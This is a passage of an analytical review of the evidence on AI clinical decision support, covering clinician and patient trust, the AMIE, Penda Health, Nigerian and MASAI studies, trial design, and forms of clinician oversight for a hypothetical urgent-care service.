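*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, October 2026) reports a study in which 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 recommendations, 11 of them wrong. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, so on average they noticed some difference. They still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. The true acceptance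 rate for wrong recommendations may be higher, because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Participants also learned after every case whether the AI had been right. Most clinicians never get such prompt feedback, and a service whose AI is wrong in 5% of cases gives them much less practice at spotting errors than this study did.

Raising trust is therefore a poor goal for a service. The dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its advice, whether it was right or wrong. A campaign to build confidence could reduce under-reliance while increasing over-reliance. Whether patients gained would depend on how often the AI was right when the clinician was not. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, recommends assessing whether trust changes with evidence about the system's performance. If the urgent-care service told its clinicians that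 the AI had become less reliable on abdominal pain, their trust should fall for those cases and stay the same for sore throats.

### Patients' trust and disclosure

In surveys, patients are divided about medical AI. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a 2025 survey of more than 13,000 people, 43.6% trusted AI to give them accurate information about their diagnosis, and 48.5% were confident that it would improve health care. Confidence that it would improve health care was 51% among men, 45% among women and 77% among the small group who called themselves experts on AI.

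These figures describe attitudes to something many respondents have never knowingly used. In *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, a 2026 survey at a US safety-net hospital, 84% of patients knew of commercial uses of AI, but only 43% had heard of AI for diagnosing disease. Only 313 people replied, 5% of those invited. The researchers weighted the answers to match the hospital's patients, but weighting can't correct for the possibility that people with strong views were more likely to respond. A service that plans to offer an AI would learn more from the opinions of patients who have just used one, such as those in Google's clinic study of AMIE.

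The wording of the question also matters. Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, asked US adults whether they trusted their health system to use AI responsibly and protect them from harm. A patient could reasonably think an AI is accurate but doubt that the company using it would put safety before cost, while another might know nothing about AI but trust her hospital to choose well. The people interviewed for *Consumer Perspectives on Trust in and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence* in 2026 mostly wanted AI to support clinicians, and wanted clinicians to keep control and make the final decisions.

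Patients who say they doubt AI may still follow its bad advice. Kopka and colleagues cite an MIT study in which patients often trusted an AI's medical recommendations more than a clinician's, even when the AI was wrong. They also mention a man who was hospitalized with bromide poisoning after following ChatGPT's advice on eating less salt.

A service can measure patients' reliance with the same three records. Before the advice appears, the app could ask the woman with the burning pain what she plans to do, and she might choose "wait and see". If the clinician then tells her to have a heart tracing that evening, the service could call her the next day to find out whether she went. This check matters because urgent advice can't protect patients who ignore it, and a satisfaction score would not show whether they followed it.

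Most patients in recent studies want to know when AI is involved, especially if it affects their treatment. Among 42 heart patients in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), 28 said it was important to learn about every use of AI in their care. In focus groups, several wanted to know about its role in diagnosis, surgery or monitoring but did not care about its role in scheduling appointments. One wanted to know about AI use so they would know whom to contact if something went wrong.

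Others see less need for disclosure. In *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, also from 2025, a developer pointed out that doctors don't tell patients each time they consult a book or the internet. A few clinicians thought patients cared only about the diagnosis, and some patients agreed. The comparison with a book is weak for the urgent-care service because its AI questions patients itself. A patient who doesn't know this may leave out something she expects a doctor to ask about, or assume a person has already judged her answers harmless.

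Before the first question, the service could tell patients that an AI will take the history and draft the advice, and that a named clinician will review both. This notice must be true, because if reviewers usually approve the summary without opening the conversation, it will make patients more confident in a review that hardly takes place.

Before settling on the wording of a notice, the service could randomly assign patients to different versions and compare what they do. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, a 2026 paper with two experiments, has useful questions for this, with separate measures of trust in the medical decision, trust in the provider, the feeling that the provider would overlook one's individual circumstances, and willingness to follow the advice. A notice might lower trust in the decision without changing willingness to follow the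 advice, which would be a good reason to keep it.

### Collecting the data in routine work

In routine work, the clinician's first answer is usually missing because the service shows her the AI's draft straight away. But an alert that responds to what a clinician has already written, as in the Kenyan clinics, can leave her first answer on record. An AI that makes suggestions during a consultation, like the one in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, may influence her before she has formed a view.

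The urgent-care service could ask for a first answer in a random 2% of consultations, or 20 a day. In these cases the screen would show the conversation and hide the draft until the clinician had recorded the urgency and her leading diagnosis. At three extra minutes per case, this would cost an hour of clinicians' time a day. Experts would then judge the cases in which her first answer differed from the AI's, without knowing which was whose. They don't need to judge the rest to calculate the two ratios, since she and the AI were then both right or both wrong. (They do need a sample of those cases to estimate the residual error rate.)

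This method takes time to produce useful numbers. In 30 days the service would collect 600 first answers. If the AI was wrong in 5% of cases and the clinicians' first answer was right in two-thirds of those, only 20 cases would count towards relative self-reliance. If clinicians kept the right answer in 12 of the 20, the estimate would be 60%, with a confidence interval from 36% to 81%. At the same rates, three months would yield 60 cases and narrow the interval to about 46% to 72%. With 30 clinicians, that would average two cases each, enough to judge the team as a whole but not to rank individuals fairly.

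Asking for a first answer also changes behaviour. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, among the few measures that have improved reliance. Clinicians will therefore probably rely on the AI more appropriately in the 20 sampled cases than in the other 980. The service can estimate the difference by having experts judge the final advice in a random selection of cases from each group. If the advice is much safer in the sampled cases, the service has a reason to ask for first answers more often.

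Another method is to compare clinicians with and without the AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot interviewed some patients before they saw a specialist. A computer analysis of the physicians' notes identified which patients had used the chatbot no better than chance. The researchers also found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. These results are good evidence against wholesale copying. They don't rule out that physicians accepted the few suggestions that were wrong, because a handful of copied errors would barely change the notes overall.

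Software logs are the easiest source of data to collect, since they cover every case and require no extra work from clinicians. They can show how long the clinician had the draft open, whether she scrolled through the conversation and what she edited. But the same action can mean different things. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identified copy-and-paste patterns among people with both high and low over-reliance when they planned trips. When people summarised articles, it linked long stretches of scrolling to low over-reliance.

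The service should therefore use logs to choose which cases to examine, and measure error rates through expert review or by planting errors in drafts. If a clinician approved the reflux draft after 15 seconds without opening the conversation, the case would be worth examining. But a clinician who spent four minutes on the draft might still have missed the detail about the stairs.

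## First use with patients and controlled trials

After an AI has done well with actors, on past records and in silent mode, a careful service starts by using it with a small group of consenting patients. The service decides in advance what would make it stop, and a clinician watches every conversation.

Consent is voluntary only if patients can refuse without any disadvantage. A patient of the urgent-care service who declines the AI should reach a clinician as quickly as one who accepts it, or people in pain will agree to whatever is faster. Live supervision, in which a clinician watches the AI's conversation with a patient and can stop it, probably takes more clinician time than the AI saves. It is still justified for the first patients, because the clinician can step in before anyone acts on bad advice.

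A stopping rule states which events, or how many of them, will halt a study. Suppose the urgent-care service will halt its study if supervisors have to interrupt three or more of the first 100 conversations. An AI with a long-run interruption rate of 1% has about an 8% chance of triggering this rule through bad luck, while one with a rate of 5% has an 88% chance. If the limit were two interruptions, these chances would rise to 26% and 96%, so a stricter rule catches more bad systems but also halts more good ones. Some events should halt the study the first time they happen, such as the AI telling a patient with signs of a heart attack to stay at home.

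Larger trials also need a rule for when to stop early because of good results. If researchers test for a benefit five times as the data come in, each time at the usual 5% level, a useless AI has about a 14% chance of looking effective at least once. They should therefore require stronger evidence at each early test, or commit to finishing the trial however promising the early results look.

Two guidelines list what researchers should report. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early, small-scale use of AI decision support with patients. Its items include who used the AI, whether they followed its advice, what errors and harms occurred, and whether anyone changed the system during the study. CONSORT-AI (2020) adds items to the standard checklist for randomised trials, including the version of the AI, how people used its output and an analysis of its errors. A study can report every item on either list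 and still be too small or measure the wrong thing.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google tried the text version of AMIE with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The clinician who then saw the patient received the transcript and a summary.

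The clinic's triage staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care. The study also excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. Two patients still raised excluded problems during the chat, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health, that differed from the reasons recorded for their appointments.

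A doctor watched each conversation over a video call with screen sharing and had instructions to stop it in four situations:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress related to the AI
- a potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

Afterwards the same doctor talked with the patient and corrected any mistakes. Recruitment paused as planned after the first ten patients while hospital staff read the transcripts and checked that the supervision was working. They did not change the protocol.

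The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 conversations, but they made remarks to the patient in three. One remark asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. A service that reviews conversations only afterwards would need its reviewers to notice such gaps. The confidence interval for this rate of three in 100 is 0.6% to 8.5%, which would be 6 to 85 patients a day in the urgent-care service.

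None of the 100 conversations was stopped, which by the rule of three is consistent with a true stop rate as high as 3%. After 50 patients, the researchers switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. Each version therefore had only about 50 conversations, so the results for the final version are consistent with a rate as high as 6%.

No patient in the study went on to emergency care, so the result also doesn't show whether AMIE would have sent a patient there when necessary. If the woman with the burning pain had mentioned the stairs to the triage staff, she would probably never have reached the AI. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they behaved.

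AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases where the patient attended the appointment. It was among the first three in 75% and came first in 56%. Three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output established the final diagnosis from each patient's chart eight weeks later. In 52 cases, though, no test had confirmed the diagnosis in the chart, and the clinician who made it may have read AMIE's list before the visit. This could have made AMIE look more accurate than it was.

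Doctors who didn't know the source of each plan rated AMIE's and the clinicians' plans as similarly safe and appropriate, but found the clinicians' more practical and cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, the clinicians said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary.

Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat and stayed at the higher level after they saw their clinician. But patients answered the second questionnaire after talking with the supervising doctor, so the doctor may have caused some of the improvement. Fewer than half thought that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy.

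The participants were also younger than the clinic's usual patients. About half were under 50, while people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed more time, because they typed slowly or had long lists of medicines. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in Google's own summary, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, that without a control group the study can't show whether AMIE improved on the clinic's normal way of working.

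### Penda Health's first study

The largest body of evidence on an LLM in everyday care comes from Penda Health, a group of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and work without a doctor in the room. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the record each time the clinical officer completes a section. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate concerns and red for serious ones. The clinical officer must acknowledge a red alert but may overrule it.

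From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports on 39,849 visits, though its group totals add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They avoided one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

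When two physicians rated the same visit, they often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). Random disagreement of this kind would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study, notes by clinicians using it had a median of about 600 characters, against 490 in the other group.

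The tool also had little effect until Penda encouraged clinicians to use it. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left almost as many red alerts unresolved as clinicians without it would have, and the reduction in treatment errors was only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed each clinician how they ranked. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. A hospital that buys similar software without the coaching should not expect a 13% reduction in treatment errors. It should also allow for longer visits, since the median was 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without.

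Patients did not clearly benefit. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. This difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40% of patients.

Penda's safety reports include one death in each group that better use of the alerts might have prevented. In the group without the AI tool, the software recorded several red alerts for a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat but did not show them to the clinician. In the AI group, red alerts recommended giving oxygen to an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the display was unreliable in the first weeks.

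OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. A trial with more independent funding, and with patient outcomes as its main measure, began four days after the study ended.

### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research.

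The researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients so that consultations with the AI would not influence those without it. In the first study, the share of AI-group visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, so clinicians had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before the AI flagged them.

A trial that randomises clinicians needs more patients than one that randomises patients individually, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. If each clinician sees *m* patients and the correlation between their results is ρ, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a factor of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. With that factor, 9,000 patients provide as much information as 6,000 individually randomised ones.

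The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription, and death. Research assistants called patients after 3 and 14 days, and two physicians judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which clinicians had the AI.

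Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Because failures were rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of risks, so 0.77 means about 23% fewer failures with the AI. The unadjusted odds ratio was 1.08, or about 8% more failures with the AI.

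#### How adjustment can reverse a result

Such a reversal can happen when one group has more patients from clinics where failures are common. In this invented example, the AI reduces failures by a quarter in both clinics:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
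| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The overall rate is higher with the AI only because most of its patients came from the clinic with sicker patients. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion.

Penda's clinics were unevenly divided in the same way. At Zimmerman, 1,088 patients saw a clinician who had the AI and 401 saw one who didn't. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal or give failure rates for each clinic, so the uneven division is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation. The adjustment also accounted for differences between clinicians, so a few clinicians in the AI group with unusually many failures could have had a similar effect. Balancing the two groups within each clinic, as Penda did in its first study, would probably have reduced the problem.

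The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but treating it as a benefit that narrowly missed significance would be a mistake. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but does not mention that failures were slightly more common in the AI group before adjustment. The trial makes a large effect in either direction unlikely. Its results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

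The trial provides less evidence about rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalized, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction in the odds of these events to almost a doubling. An independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend pausing or ending the trial. The researchers set no rule for stopping early for benefit, because the AI only advised clinicians.

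#### Why better notes need not change outcomes

Physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 consultations. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. Yet patients recovered about equally well in both groups.

One reason is that many people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). If clinicians' errors caused one in five treatment failures, and an AI prevented a quarter of those errors, failures would fall by only 5%, from 2.0% to 1.9%. A trial would need about 300,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, even before allowing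 for clustering. The Penda trial was large enough to detect a halving, from 2% to 1%. According to Michigan Public, the researcher Bilal Mateen estimates that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. Treating high blood pressure, for example, prevents strokes years later. But clinicians with the AI did not diagnose high blood pressure more often (4.7% of adults, against 5.5% without it), and they did not clearly improve their use of antibiotics or malaria drugs. On these measures at least, the AI seems to have improved the notes more than the care. The clearest practical gain was in cost, since spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient and running the LLM cost 4 cents.

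### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

A third explanation is that clinicians did not act on much of the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and what clinicians did about them:

| Judgment | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Advice neutral | 4.0% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
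| Clinician followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Clinician did not follow it | 23.2% |
| Clinician's decision justified | 28.4% |
| Clinician's decision not justified | 71.6% |

The main problem here was under-reliance, which went beyond ignoring alerts. Clinicians disregarded the advice in only 232 cases, but the physicians considered 716 decisions unjustified, so in at least 484 of those the clinician had followed the advice at least partly. For example, a clinician who gets a red alert about missing tests and a wrong drug might order the tests but keep the drug. The urgent-care service would miss such errors if it counted any edit after a warning as a success.

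These figures aren't enough to calculate the two reliance ratios, because advice can be safe and appropriate even when the clinician's own plan was also acceptable. The physicians reviewed only red alerts, so the figures also leave out over-reliance on silence, in which the AI displays green for a serious error and the clinician takes that as approval.

The physicians may have judged the clinicians too harshly. One clinical officer in Penda's first study complained that the AI kept objecting to injections even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Clinicians may also have known things that were not in the notes, such as which drugs the patient could afford.

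Newer models than GPT-4o would probably give better advice. But about 92% of GPT-4o's red alerts were already acceptable, so that figure could improve only slightly. A better model might find errors that GPT-4o missed, but it would not by itself lead clinicians to act, and treatment failures would still be too rare to measure easily.

### Asking physicians who saw the same patients

Both Penda studies judged the quality of care from notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, shows why that can mislead. In the study, 21 community health workers examined patients and wrote care plans, which they could revise after feedback from an LLM. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two versions of the plan without being told which was which. Because the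 AI's advice never affected treatment, a service can use this design to study how clinicians react to an AI without exposing patients to its errors.

The health workers said the AI helped them provide better care in 95% of the 642 visits for which they answered the question, and they changed their prescriptions in 54% of all 660. The physicians, however, saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the AI's feedback lowered this by about one percentage point, which could have been chance. Fewer plans left out a necessary medicine, but the number of tests the physicians thought useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

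Laboratory tests provided a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. After the AI's feedback, health workers requested 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary tract infection, with one positive result in each group. They dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that last case, the AI had advised confirming a positive test before treating, but the health worker removed the test and kept the malaria drug.

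Doctors from a local university and teaching hospital reviewed the notes of 59 of the patients and found that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after revision. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a fall of only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with high blood pressure. The reviewers may have been right, since they had more training, or the physicians may have known that a patient would not keep taking the tablets. Abaluck and colleagues chose these 59 patients because the physicians' ratings were unusually bad or had changed a lot, so the size of the gap may not apply to other patients.

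The health workers were also only slightly better than chance at picking useful advice. Of all the AI's suggested changes, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of the changes they followed. The 53% is not directly comparable with the 92% of acceptable alerts in Kenya, because the Kenyan physicians judged only the most serious warnings, using the notes, while the Nigerian study compared every suggested change with the plan of a physician who had seen the patient.

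The Nigerian study means that a service should not rely on note reviews alone, particularly when the AI has helped to write the notes, though the study doesn't prove that Penda's better notes were an illusion.

### Changing who reads what

Sweden's MASAI breast screening trial used AI to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas.

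The trial randomised 105,934 women. Its main outcome was interval cancer, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) defines as breast cancer not detected by screening but diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. This outcome suits the task well because a radiologist could have found some of these cancers.

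HealthDay (2026) reports interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the AI group is not worse than the other group by more than a margin set in advance, and it succeeded. AusDoc's headline that AI "cuts" interval cancers by 12% overstates the main result. The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, and a rough confidence interval for their ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anywhere from a reduction of about a third to an increase of almost a fifth.

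Earlier results from the trial showed clearer gains. The ASCO Post reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, and that AI-supported readings detected 29% more cancers without more false positives. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also describes fewer advanced or aggressive cancers appearing between screenings.

MASAI could show a practical benefit without showing that patients did better, because radiologists did much less work and the women were not measurably worse off. Penda's tool added a check to work that clinicians still had to do, so it had to be justified mainly by better patient health. The urgent-care service is closer to MASAI because its AI is meant to save clinicians time. It could also copy MASAI's division of labour by having two clinicians review high-risk consultations and one review the rest. But urgent care is more varied and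 harder to follow up than mammography, which is a single, well-defined task where many missed cancers come to light later.

### The trial in telemedicine

The study most relevant to the urgent-care service has not yet reported results. In February, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* that Google and Included Health, a US virtual care provider, would randomise consenting patients across the country in a trial comparing Google's conversational AI with standard clinical practice. The trial still needed ethics board approval, and the announcement did not give a main outcome or the number of patients.

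Google has since said it launched the study, which Palepu and Schaekermann later described as ongoing. When results appear, a telemedicine provider should check who supervised the AI, whether patients with possible emergencies could take part, and whether the trial measured serious errors or mainly satisfaction and time. Until then, the urgent-care service cannot know from a randomised trial of this kind whether an AI that takes histories from real patients online is as safe as its clinicians.

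### Designing a trial for the urgent-care service

The service could start with 100 supervised conversations and, if these go well, run its own randomised trial. The trial's main outcome could be a serious error in the advice the patient receives. Such errors are more common than deaths or hospital admissions, and the AI and the clinician have more control over them. Experts would judge the advice without knowing which group the patient was in.

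Given the Nigerian results, the experts should judge the AI's advice on more than the written conversation. A clinician who has not seen the AI's draft could telephone a random sample of patients within a few hours and take a fresh history, which might reveal a problem the AI never asked about. The caller must be able to correct wrong advice immediately, but the experts should still count it as an error.

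The comparison group should be patients who see the service's clinicians without the AI during the same weeks, at the usual 12 minutes per consultation. The statement of intended use instead names 1,000 consultations from before the launch. Those are useful for planning, but a flu season or a change in staff could alter the error rate between the two periods.

Because the AI is supposed to save time, a non-inferiority trial makes sense. Suppose clinicians alone leave a serious error in 1% of cases, and the service will accept an increase of at most half a percentage point. If the AI makes no difference, the trial needs about 6,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of showing that any increase is within this margin. The service sees enough patients for both groups in under two weeks, but at ten minutes per case, one expert would need about 2,100 hours to judge them all. Doubling the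 margin would reduce the work to a quarter, but saving experts' time is a poor reason to accept up to ten more serious errors a day instead of five.

Randomising clinicians, as Penda did, would not work here. With 30 clinicians and the correlation that Agweyu and colleagues assumed, even an unlimited number of patients would provide no more information than about 5,300 individually randomised ones, and the trial needs 12,400. The app should therefore randomise patients, so each clinician will work both with and without the AI.

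This brings back the problem of carryover, because clinicians might learn useful questions from the AI or become less careful at taking histories themselves. Carryover can hide a benefit in a trial that looks for an improvement, and it can hide harm in a non-inferiority trial. If the AI makes clinicians worse at working alone, the group with the AI may look good only by comparison. The service should therefore check whether the error rate in the group without the AI rises during the trial, and compare it with the rate before launch.

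Missed heart attacks are too rare to be the trial's main outcome. Suppose a service sees two serious heart cases a day, its clinicians miss 10% of them, and it hopes the AI will halve that rate. The trial would need about 430 of these patients in each group, which would take more than 14 months even if every one of them joined. The safety board should still see each missed case as it happens, under a stopping rule that does not require statistical significance.

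## Organising clinicians' oversight of the AI

During a trial, researchers and a safety board watch the AI closely. In routine use, the service has to decide which cases clinicians check, when they check them and how long they may take. The table compares five arrangements for the urgent-care service. The assumptions are that a conversation lasts ten minutes, a case review takes four minutes, a flag picks out 15% of cases and a random sample covers 5%. Clinicians working without the AI would need 200 hours for the same 1,000 consultations.

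| Form of oversight | What it can catch | Delay for the patient | Clinician time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | A missing question or a dangerous reply, while the patient is still there | None, if a supervisor is free | 167 hours |
| Approval of every case | Errors that show in the draft or the conversation | Every patient waits for a reviewer | 67 hours |
| Review of flagged cases | Errors in the kinds of case that the flag recognises | Only flagged patients wait | 10 hours |
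| Review of a random sample | Common faults, usually after patients have the advice | None | 3 hours |
| A second AI that checks the first | Errors that it can recognise in the text of any case | Seconds | Time spent on its alarms |

Live supervision is the best way to catch a question that the AI failed to ask, but it saves little time. The French telehealth company Alan uses a slightly less time-consuming version for its chat agent, Mo. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. A patient could read a bad reply minutes before a doctor corrects it, which may be why Alan excludes high-risk conversations.

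*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes oversight as "human in the loop" when a person decides whether to use each output, as when clinicians approve every case. With a "human on the loop", the AI acts first and a person checks afterwards or deals with exceptions.

### Guardrailed AMIE

Google tested approval of every case in 2025 with guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, a version of its AMIE system that takes a history but may not advise the patient. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe how it works:

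1. A dialogue agent asks about the complaint, past illnesses, medicines and family. Once it has a first list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions that would tell them apart. It then gives the patient a summary to correct and explains that a physician will see the transcript.
2. A guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, the agent rewrites it, making at most three attempts to avoid a long delay.
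3. A third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format. The letters stand for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and findings), assessment (possible diagnoses) and plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
4. A physician opens the case on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. She can edit everything except the transcript.
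5. She approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis or plan before then.

Letting the patient correct the summary is an easy safeguard, but the patient can't correct the note, which g-AMIE writes afterwards. In one simulated case, g-AMIE left pain in the upper right abdomen out of the note, then listed the absence of that pain as a reason to doubt an inflamed gallbladder.

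The ban on advice also creates a hazard in emergencies. "Go to an emergency department now" is a tailored recommendation, so an AI that follows the rule strictly can't say it. A service that copies this design needs a separate route for emergencies, such as immediate transfer to the duty clinician.

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE in text conversations with actors playing 60 scenarios. For each scenario, the same actor also consulted a physician with at most about five years' experience, and either a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, these clinicians could not give advice and had to write the same kind of note. More experienced physicians then reviewed each case without knowing who had taken the history.

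| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice during the history | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

An automated grader produced the diagnostic scores, though independent physicians also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses higher. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the clinicians. Doctors learn to connect their questions to a diagnosis and normally tell the patient what they think, and they had no training in working under this ban. The figures therefore show that g-AMIE can do this particular job, but not that it is a better clinician. Its plans covered only 38.5% of the next steps that the scenarios called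 for, against 33% to 34% for the clinicians.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, but the comparison was not randomised. If the urgent-care service saved the same proportion of time on its 12-minute consultations, each review would take about seven minutes, and 1,000 reviews a day would take 120 hours instead of the 67 in the table.

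### What the reviewers' edits did

The reviewing physician's edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios (6.7%), reduced it in 13 (21.7%) and left it unchanged in 43 (71.7%). If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to four would occur about 5% of the time.

Part of this may be an artefact, because a diagnosis already rated highly has more room to fall than to rise, so random variation in the ratings would produce more apparent harm than benefit. The clinicians' weaker diagnoses had more room to improve, and edits did generally improve them. The reviewers also made some changes, such as shortening g-AMIE's long notes or removing its justification for a diagnosis, for reasons that the raters may not have shared.

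Reviewers' edits also consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up and improved its follow-up recommendations, although they generally made its choice of tests worse. The independent physicians judged the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases. In 43.3% they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, and in 6.7% they thought there was too little information to decide.

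This is good evidence against assuming that an experienced doctor's changes make a draft safer, but weak evidence against review in general, because the reviewers had no specific training and could not question the patient themselves. In interviews reported in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025), the reviewers also described the work as mentally demanding, though they did it for a study, without a queue of waiting patients.

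### How many errors remain

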